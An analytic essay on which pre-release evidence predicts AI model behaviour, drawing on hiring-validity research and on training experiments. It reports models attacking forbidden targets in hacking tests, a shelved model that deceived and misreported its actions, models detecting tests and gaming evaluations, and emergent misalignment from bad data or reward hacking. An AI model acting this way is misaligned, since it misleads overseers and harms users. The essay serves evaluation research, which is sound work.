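# Which Information Available Before Release Predicts How an AI Model Behaves in Use

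## What is known before release and what it is meant to predict

Before the public has used an AI model, its developer decides whether to release it, customers decide whether to build on it, and regulators decide whether to intervene. They have only indirect evidence of how it will behave. They can check where the training data came from, read the developer's documentation, compare test scores, or watch the model do trial work. Employers choose among similar kinds of evidence about applicants, and hiring researchers have spent decades measuring how well each kind predicts job performance. No single study compares all four kinds for AI models, so anyone who wants to rank them has to combine studies that measured different things.

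Two basic terms come from hiring research. A *predictor* is information available before release that someone uses to forecast a model's behaviour after release. The *criterion* is the behaviour being forecast, together with the way of measuring it.

### Four kinds of information

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the launch documents include an example of each kind.

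*Training-data provenance* is the record of where a model's training data came from and how the developer selected and processed it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides this record for the European market in seven pages of tick-boxes and short answers. According to the form, the training text ran to more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), the top band available, and OpenAI's crawler gathered web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026. The only public dataset named is Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. OpenAI also ticked the boxes for data from users of its products, such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and for synthetic text, some of it written by earlier OpenAI models. The form gives no proportions, so a reader cannot tell whether synthetic text made up a hundredth of the training data or half of it. It describes the filtering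 only in general terms ("quality and safety") and provides very little basis for forecasting deceptive behaviour.

A *model card* is a developer's published description of a model, its tests and its limits. The longer versions for leading models are called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a few sentences on training data and consists mostly of test results. The tests cover refusals of harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors, and alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what its developer and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has chapters on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on AI self-improvement. A card is therefore partly a collection of other predictors, such as test results. Its contents can also change after launch. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card three times in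 September, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test and once to add warnings that a clean result proves little.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Such scores can mislead if the training data contained the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) raises that worry about ExploitBench, and the company built a second version from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version too.

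In a *task-realistic trial*, the model does the work it will be used for under conditions close to real use, much like a work sample in hiring. One example is a *deployment simulation*, in which the developer gives an unreleased model real past work to continue and counts its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks from inside OpenAI, and Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. In the system card, OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about risk within the company, because outside customers bring different work.

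### The behaviour in question

For safety, the criterion is how often and how severely a released model does things that its developer and users would not want, such as making a purchase without asking or claiming to have run a check that it didn't. Developers and users can disagree, as when a user asks for help with fraud and the developer forbids it. OpenAI scores such cases by its own safety policies.

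Safety benchmarks tend not to measure how severe a harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used. Under pass/fail scoring, a model that insults one user in a hundred gets the same score as a model that deletes the files of one user in a hundred. The review also found that 170 of the benchmarks test only for kinds of harm that their designers had already thought of, so they are poorly suited to finding other kinds.

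It also matters whether a test measures a model's capability, meaning what it can do when testers draw out its best effort, or its tendency, meaning how often it does something in given circumstances. OpenAI reported the two separately for Astra. It judged that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance, making it the first OpenAI model to reach the capability level the company calls Critical. To measure tendency, testers gave models hacking exercises that were nearly or entirely impossible and placed an easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the models were not supposed to attack. Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

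High capability therefore makes the worst case more severe but doesn't determine how often it occurs. A tendency also has no single true value. Sol's rate of straying beyond the authorised target is 48% on OpenAI's launch page and 55.4% in the system card, and the effort setting may well explain the difference.

Customers also use the model only as part of a deployed system, which adds filters, tools and standing instructions. The system card shows how much one instruction can matter. OpenAI tested four models in realistic office software, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, and counted the tasks that had an unwanted outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment. It then repeated the test with a "confirmation policy", an instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask the user, and which customers get by default.

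| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Filters can matter even more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of that later model which, with its biological filters off, refused almost none of the hazardous requests in one test. Variants with the full production safeguards refused all of them. The result with full safeguards is the better predictor for ordinary customers, while the unfiltered result is the better predictor for people who have bypassed the filters or whom OpenAI trusts enough to switch them off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused without the filters' help.

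### Correlation, rank and base rate

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such relation. The correlation between the first and second columns of the table is 0.98. When one set of numbers is a predictor and the other is the criterion, the correlation is the usual way to state *predictive validity*, which is how closely the predictor tracks the criterion. In this example the second column only stands in for a criterion, since both columns are test results, and four models are far too few for a serious estimate.

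*Rank correlation* compares the order of the numbers and ignores their sizes. Luna did worst without the policy and Sol did worst with it, so the two orders differ by one swap and the rank correlation is 0.8. A buyer choosing between models may need only the order.

Neither correlation shows whether the rates themselves agree, because both would stay the same if every number in the second column were multiplied by ten. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still badly mispredict how many incidents to expect. The natural measure of that error is the *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. If the forecast is one failure in 10,000 conversations and the observed rate is one in 2,000, the multiplicative error is five. OpenAI warns several times in the system card that error rates on its deliberately hard test sets do not represent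 *production traffic*, the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles, and offers those rates for comparing one model with another.

One reason for the mismatch is the *base rate*, how often something occurs in the whole population of cases. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. On one benchmark, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying the two percentages for each category gives about 0.001% of all traffic for self-harm and 0.9% for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints 0.12% for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) These weighted figures measure exposure rather than harm, and self-harm,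 though rarer, is arguably graver.

Low base rates also make the criterion hard to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations, and an automatic monitor catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The monitor raises about 1,090 flags, of which about 1,000 are false. A study that counted every flag as misbehavior would overstate the rate about elevenfold.

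### The models nobody gets to see

Hiring researchers can compare test scores with job performance only for the applicants whom the employer hired. When only those who passed a test can be observed afterwards, the observed correlation is weaker, an effect called *range restriction*. In the table, removing Astra leaves three fairly similar models and lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.88 and the rank correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, although neither test has changed. In the simple case, a standard formula gives the observed correlation as *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²), where *r* is the true correlation and *u* is the standard deviation of test scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before it. If *r* is 0.5 and selection halves the standard deviation, the observed correlation is about 0.28.

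Release decisions select in the same way, and one such decision became public in September 2026. OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. The company confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done.

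Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been the right decision, but nobody will be able to check, because without public use there is no behavior to compare with the test result. The model might have misled ChatGPT users every day, or its deceptions might have been peculiar to the tests. The record is lopsided because a model that passes and then misbehaves eventually appears in it, while a model that fails and would have behaved well never does. The formula above can be reversed to estimate the full correlation, but this requires knowing how widely test scores varied among all the candidate models, including the rejected ones, and assuming that the same relation would have held for them.

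### How much a clean test rules out

The failures that people fear most are rare, which limits what any trial can show about them. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

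A hundred thousand clean conversations therefore rule out only rates above about 0.003%. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If each of them held one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.003% would mean 21,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean conversations. By the same rule, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 Codex tasks could still occur about once in every 18,000 tasks.

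All this assumes favourable conditions. Ten thousand rewordings of the same ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and any failure the grader misses counts as a success. The bound also applies only to the kind of situation the tester sampled. OpenAI makes this point about its trap for Astra, where the zero result came from two planted targets in unusually hard hacking exercises and is limited evidence about anything else.

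### The evaluation gap

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey with over 100 expert contributors, describes an evaluation gap, meaning that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release became harder over the preceding year. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call *evaluation awareness* and which may change how the models behave. They also more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, earning a score without doing what the test designers meant to measure. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. The report also calls abilities "jagged" because leading systems succeed at hard tasks but fail at some that look simpler, so even a score earned without loopholes does not reliably predict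 performance on another task.

That verdict is about benchmark scores taken alone. An unreliable score can still predict behavior better than a form about data sources, and the same two weaknesses could make a realistic trial unreliable if the model recognizes that it is a test.

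## What hiring research found about credentials and work samples

Employers often hear that work samples predict job performance well and that degrees and years of experience predict it poorly. The NSW Public Service Commission's *Validity of assessment methods in predicting job performance*, an undated page in an Australian state government's hiring guide, lists correlations with job performance of 0.54 for a work sample test, 0.18 for years of experience and 0.10 for years of education. If a similar ranking held for AI models, a customer could spend less time reading the form about training data and more time watching trial runs.

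Education and experience are still weak predictors of job performance, and work samples still predict it better than either. But the estimate for work samples has fallen by more than a third since those figures first appeared, and three other methods now rank above them.

### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

The guide took its figures from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing workers. The paper relied on meta-analyses, which pool many separate studies of the same question. The studies usually measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, though some used production or sales records.

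In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the evidence and lowered most of the validity estimates. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), the same four researchers compared the old and new estimates and added how much each one varies between settings.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value that one setting in ten falls below |
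|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | no new estimate | – |

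In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed procedure. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Biodata questionnaires ask about a person's past life and work, and "empirically keyed" ones are scored using the answers that went with good performance in an earlier sample. These have a slightly lower average validity, but their validity doesn't drop as far in unfavorable settings, so Sackett and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse employer might prefer them.

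Experience predicts job performance even less well in newer data than it did in 1998. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 samples with nearly 11,800 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and later performance. Counting only relevant experience raised the correlation to 0.07. The correlation between experience and turnover was zero. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the job.

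The 0.10 for education applies among people who have applied for the same job, and those people have largely sorted themselves by education already. Schmidt and Hunter give the example of a semi-skilled manual job whose applicants have between 9 and 12 years of schooling. Education strongly affects which jobs people can get, but it varies much less within one pool of applicants, which is presumably part of the reason it predicts so little there.

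How well an applicant's record predicts performance also depends on how the employer scores it. The "point method", which Schmidt and Hunter call credentialistic, gives a fixed number of points for each year of experience, each course and each training programme. The total correlates only 0.11 with performance. Another method asks applicants to describe past achievements and scores the descriptions against worked examples. The 1998 figure for that method is 0.45, but I would not rely on it because it comes from just five studies in a technical report that is now hard to find. Still, the 0.38 for biodata also suggests that a record of someone's past can predict performance quite well once somebody has checked which parts of it go with good work.

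### Why the estimates fell

The estimated correlation between work samples and job performance fell from 0.54 to 0.33 because newer studies replaced older ones. The 0.54 originated in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984). The 0.33 comes from a later meta-analysis of 54 studies, whose average raw correlation was 0.26 before correcting for errors in measuring performance. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the long dispute over that correction does not affect them.

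Statistical corrections greatly affect the estimates for other hiring measures, especially cognitive ability tests. Hunter's analysis of a US government test battery started from an average observed correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Those ratings are noisy, and Hunter assumed that two supervisors rating the same worker would agree with a correlation of 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 to correct for the noise gives 0.36. Hunter then corrected for range restriction, which added another 42% and produced the widely cited 0.51.

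Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formula but object to the numbers meta-analysts put into it. The formula requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which few studies report. Meta-analysts usually took the average correction from those few studies and applied it to every study. But those few studies tested applicants, and the employer had often used the same test to choose among them. About 80% of the studies tested people the employer had already hired by some other method. That method narrowed the spread of their test scores only to the extent that it favoured the same people as the test.

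If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores falls to 0.60 of its value among all applicants, and the correction is large. If the employer instead hires by another method that correlates 0.50 with the test, Sackett and colleagues show that the standard deviation stays at about 0.90 of that value or above, unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. They made no correction where they lacked the data for a sound one, and after pooling several datasets they estimated the validity of ability tests at 0.31.

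*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions under which range restriction can be substantial among current employees too, for instance if the old hiring method closely resembled the new test. The response in the same journal, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, grants that such settings exist but treats them as uncommon. Other critics argued that omitting a correction because data are lacking is itself a choice, and that a deliberately low estimate is still biased.

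Critics also noted that studies of applicants and studies of current employees find similar raw correlations for ability tests, which would be odd if range restriction mainly affected the applicant studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answered that in many studies of applicants the employer never used the scores. They cite a 1984 review that separated these cases and found average correlations of 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for studies that followed people over time without using the test to hire, and 0.26 where the employer did use it. This order fits the idea that selecting on a test lowers its correlation, although the differences are modest.

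The same reply revisits Hunter's estimate that applicants' scores were about 50% more spread out than workers' scores. In newer data on about 38,000 people, Hunter's method with a standard adjustment puts the difference at only 6%. A 2019 reanalysis of the older data supports the revision less. With the same adjustment, it implies a difference of about 16%, which would raise Hunter's 0.36 to about 0.41 under the simplest correction formula. That is midway between the two camps' estimates, so 0.31 may be somewhat low for those older jobs.

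The figure may be too high for current jobs. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, co-authored by Sackett, found a corrected correlation of 0.23 between cognitive ability and job performance. Critics suspected that the sample leaned towards studies promoting rival tests. Sackett and colleagues compared studies that found a rival test useful with those that did not, and reported no difference in how well ability predicted performance.

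None of this shows that credentials predict job performance well. It is still unclear whether work samples predict it better than general ability tests do, because the estimated validity of work samples, 0.33, is higher than some defensible estimates for ability tests and lower than others.

### From correlations to decisions

Suppose that half of all applicants would succeed in a job and that the employer hires the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves with a straight-line relation between them), the share of applicants who both score in the top half and would succeed is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Dividing by the half whom the employer hires gives the success rate among them:

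success rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Hiring at random is right 50% of the time. Choosing by years of education, with *r* at 0.10, raises that to 53%, and choosing by structured interview raises it to 64%. For work samples, the figure is 61% on the new estimate and 68% on the old one. On the new estimate, choosing 100 people by work sample gives about eight more correct hires than choosing by education, but 39 are still wrong.

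Schmidt and Hunter prefer to express the value of a hiring method in money. They calculate the gain per hire as *r*, times the standard deviation of the value of workers' output, times the average standardised score of the people hired. They put that standard deviation at no less than 40% of salary, or $16,000 for a job paying $40,000. Hiring the top half of applicants gives an average score of about 0.80. With an *r* of 0.33, a work sample is then worth roughly $4,200 a year per hire over choosing at random, against about $1,300 for education. The gain disappears if the employer has to hire every applicant.

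Most employers use more than one method, and combinations predict better than any single method. Sackett and colleagues combined six, including an ability test, structured interviews, biodata and integrity tests, and found a validity of 0.61, or a success rate of 71% by the formula above. Leaving out the ability test lowered validity by only 0.05, whereas under the older estimates it would have lowered it by 0.20. Berry, Lievens and colleagues likewise conclude in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that employers can generally drop ability tests from such a mix with little or no loss of validity.

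A hiring method adds the most predictive value when it measures something the other methods don't. In the 1998 figures, adding an integrity test to an ability test raised validity by 0.14, while adding a work sample raised it by 0.12, even though the work sample was the better predictor on its own. The integrity test added more because its scores, unlike work sample scores, did not overlap with ability scores.

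### Best behaviour and ordinary days

A work sample shows how people perform when they know someone is watching and a job depends on the result. In a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished maximum performance, which people reach for short periods when they know someone is judging them, from typical performance, which is how they work day to day. They argued that the main difference is motivation, since nearly everyone tries hard during a test but people differ in how hard they try afterwards.

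The cashiers' everyday speed was fairly stable. The number of items they processed per minute in one week correlated 0.80, on average, with the number in another, so an employer could measure typical speed well by observing a week's work. A later meta-analysis put the correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42 across many kinds of work. By the formula above, if an employer knew every applicant's best performance exactly and hired the better half, only about 64% of those hired would be in the better half on an ordinary day.

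Military research in the 1980s relied on the same kind of observation. Trained observers with checklists watched soldiers do set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio. Sackett and colleagues regard this as maximum performance, since most soldiers would do their best for a short time while being watched. They expect ability to predict maximum performance better than it predicts everyday work. They think selecting for maximum performance can still make sense in an organisation whose training, leadership and culture keep ordinary work close to people's best.

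A long enough trial reduces the problem but has drawbacks. Schmidt and Hunter describe the job tryout, in which an employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. They put its validity at 0.44, but the 2022 revision did not use the figure because its source gives so few details. In Schmidt and Hunter's experience, supervisors dislike dismissing mediocre workers and gradually lower the standard until the tryout no longer screens anyone out.

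### Applicants who fake

Applicants have a reason to mislead that current employees lack, but most of the evidence comes from current employees. Of the 54 studies behind the 0.33 that employers quote for work samples, 53 tested people who already had the job and so had much less at stake. Sackett and colleagues say the difference in incentives to fake may be one reason results vary between studies, and note that many meta-analyses do not separate applicants from current employees.

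How much this matters probably depends on the method. It is hard to fake the ability to weld, easier to fake patience or care for an afternoon, and easier still to fake them on a questionnaire. Situational judgement tests describe a problem at work and offer several responses. One version asks what a person *should* do, and the other asks what the test-taker *would* do. Both have a validity of 0.26, so asking people to forecast their own conduct predicted no better, on average, than asking whether they knew the right answer. Nearly all of those studies tested current employees, and applicants would have a stronger reason to give the same answer to both questions.

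Integrity tests are a partial counterexample. Their scores help predict performance even though the tests seem easy to fake, since many applicants can guess what an honest person would answer. The 0.41 that Schmidt and Hunter report for them comes from studies that tested real applicants and measured their performance later, so it already reflects any faking.

### Harmful conduct at work

Employers use integrity tests mainly to avoid hiring people who will steal, fight, drink on the job or sabotage equipment. Researchers call such conduct counterproductive work behaviour, and it is the nearest thing in hiring to the failures that concern people who release AI models. Schmidt and Hunter cite a 1993 meta-analysis as evidence that the tests predict this behaviour. They also report that integrity scores do not correlate with cognitive ability, so hiring the ablest applicants does not raise them.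 Researchers have traditionally held that ability predicts task performance better than it predicts harmful conduct. Sackett and colleagues think this finding should be re-examined, because the disputed correction may have affected it too.

The ranking in the table therefore applies to overall performance, and the order for theft or sabotage could be quite different. Even for overall performance, the evidence on integrity tests is unsettled. Two large meta-analyses of studies on applicants, each covering about 7,000 people, lead to estimates of 0.44 and 0.18. A careful attempt to reconcile them failed, and the 0.31 in the table is the weighted average of the two estimates.

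Rare conduct is also harder to screen for than ordinary success. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and a test correlates 0.33 with an underlying tendency to do so. If the employer rejects the 100 worst scorers, under the same normal assumption it turns away only three or four of the ten who would steal, along with about 96 who would not.

Rojon, McDowall and Saunders (2015), in *The relationship between traditional selection assessments and workplace performance criteria specificity*, found that ability and personality measures both predict particular aspects of performance substantially better than overall performance. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that how closely a test matches the outcome it is meant to predict explains much of the variation in the table. In one of their examples, a test of judgement in dealing with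 people predicted performance at medical schools that focus on patient care but not at those that focus on basic science. They also report that matching narrow mental abilities to the tasks of a job made no substantial difference, which fits their argument less well.

### When the ranking could carry over to models

The hiring figures mostly show how well a selection method predicts a supervisor's overall rating. They are a reasonable guide to similar questions about models, such as which of several coding assistants will do the assigned work best. Hiring research gives no reason to assume that a model that completes every task also behaves well. To predict whether a model will behave safely, testers have to give it chances to misbehave and count how often it does.

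The trial also has to capture the model's typical behaviour, and it may not if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This can make the forecast wrong even if the model, unlike a job applicant, has no motive to impress anyone.

Whether training data resembles education as a predictor depends on how much the candidate models' data differs. If the leading developers all start from similar crawls of the web, a record of data sources will do little to separate their models, even if the data strongly shapes behaviour. The record could be more useful if the pool included a model trained on very different data. Its format also matters. A form with tick-boxes for types of data resembles the point method. To build something like biodata, researchers would need to check which features of past training sets went with good or bad behaviour later, which would require a good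 number of released models with measured behaviour.

Early hiring studies usually had 40 to 70 workers each, and their results disagreed so much that from the 1930s to the 1970s researchers believed that what predicted job performance differed from one workplace to the next. Schmidt and Hunter attribute most of the disagreement to statistical artefacts, above all small samples. If the true correlation was 0.33, a single study of 50 workers could easily report anything from 0.06 to 0.56. A comparison of ten or twenty AI models is even less reliable, particularly when several come from one developer and share data and training methods.

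Finally, a work sample predicts performance only if the candidate stays the same. An applicant changes little between the test and the job, whereas a developer can retrain a model or change its filters between the trial and the release. Sackett and colleagues see it as an advantage that applicants can prepare for work samples, because a welder who practises for the test becomes a better welder. But a developer who trains a model on tasks very like the trial may improve its behaviour only in the trial.

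## Training experiments on what the data reveals about the model

AI researchers can train copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect, then compare how the copies behave. These experiments show that training data can strongly change a model's behavior. They also suggest that this behavior may be hard to predict from a description of the data, because the differences that mattered were often ones that a description would leave out.

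### Labels, contents and training records

People use "provenance" to mean a dataset's label, its content or its training record, and these support quite different forecasts of how a model will behave. The label gives the dataset's source, licence and date. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra consists mostly of labels. The content is the data itself, which someone can read, search or run through a model. The training record covers what the developer did with the data: the proportions and order it used, the behaviour it rewarded, and the intermediate versions of the model it saved and tested. Customers and regulators usually see labels, and the developer keeps the full record.

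Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a very large amount of general text. In *post-training*, the developer turns that model into an assistant, partly by *fine-tuning* it on example conversations and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards some attempts more than others. Most experiments on data and behaviour change only the fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining a new model.

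A dataset's label supports some modest predictions. A model whose training data ends in May will probably lack information about events in June, and one trained only on English will probably write poor Thai. Labels are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave toward its users, because two datasets with the same label can have opposite effects on that behavior.

### Bad code and bad advice

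In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the Betley team's control experiment, which presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on that version produced little of the broad misalignment. "Python code with known flaws" would accurately describe both datasets, and a program that scans code for flaws would rate them the same.

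Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For example, when a user needed money fast, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

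The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because it excluded absurd or satirical replies, which models trained on obvious errors gave more often. Still, the wrong answers that a human reviewer would find hardest to catch caused at least as much misalignment as the obvious ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on ordinary human writing causes broad misalignment. The OpenAI team found that human-written data did so only when fine-tuning had left the model slightly incoherent or when the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused broad misalignment,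 and the downvoted answers caused more. User votes therefore correctly indicated which dataset was worse, but a reviewer who approved the upvoted answers as safe would have been wrong.

The effect of bad training data also depends on how the developer uses it. In the OpenAI experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code removed the misalignment completely. When the data mixed right and wrong advice, misalignment depended on the share that was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as the model learned its training examples more thoroughly, as measured by its error on them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields made the broad misalignment worse. An outsider who had a complete list of the datasets, but not their order and proportions, could not tell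 a misaligned model from one that later training had corrected.

Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, even without any bad text in the data. The OpenAI team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned in many fields. A more realistic version of the problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's real coding exercises. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop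 these other behaviors, much as the security-course framing had worked for flawed code.

OpenAI's test of reward hacking on real coding tasks had a milder result. Deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but broad misalignment did not appear. So someone who knows that a model learned to cheat in training still can't be sure how much its other behavior worsened.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

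*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, can happen with data that contains nothing objectionable, whereas emergent misalignment involves a flaw in the data or the reward. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as for sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those answers. They then ask the student about its favourite animal. If it names cats more often than before, it has picked up the trait from the number sequences.

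The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that preferred owls named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, while students of a teacher that preferred crimson named crimson in 65%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

Careful filtering does not reliably stop a model's preferences from passing to another model trained on its text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano on paraphrases written by a copy of the same model that had a favourite animal. The researchers removed suspicious examples with two AI judges, keyword filters and manual checks. Two of the five animal preferences still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one did not pass measurably. The researchers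 could not fully rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases. They tested only harmless preferences, such as a fondness for dolphins or eagles, so it is unclear whether a tendency to deceive would pass through paraphrases in the same way.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in which those numbers can shift, and the teacher's shift leaves a faint trace in whatever the teacher writes. Students trained on data generated with the shift named cats about 20 times as often as the unmodified model did. When the researchers removed that direction from the training data, the transfer stopped.

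Subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, although broad sets of requests can carry a trait between different models. The name of the model that wrote the synthetic data is therefore evidence of what the student might inherit, even though reading the data may reveal nothing. A forecaster would want to know which earlier OpenAI models wrote the synthetic text in GPT-6 Astra's training data and what was wrong with those models.

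### Forecasting a change before training

If activations carry the trait, a developer might measure it there before training on the data. One way is to use *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the vector for a trait such as a tendency to flatter, a researcher writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it, and the model answers the same questions under both. Subtracting the model's average activations in the discouraged answers from those in the encouraged ones gives the persona vector, a direction *v*.

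To forecast what a dataset will do, the researcher passes each training question *x* and its answer *y* through the model and records the activations, *a*(*x*, *y*). The researcher also lets the untrained model write its own answer, *y*′, and records those activations too. The forecast is the average difference along the persona vector:

average of [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)] · *v*

A large positive value means that the dataset's answers are more flattering than the model's own, so training on them should make the model more flattering. The subtraction matters because training on answers similar to the model's own changes it little.

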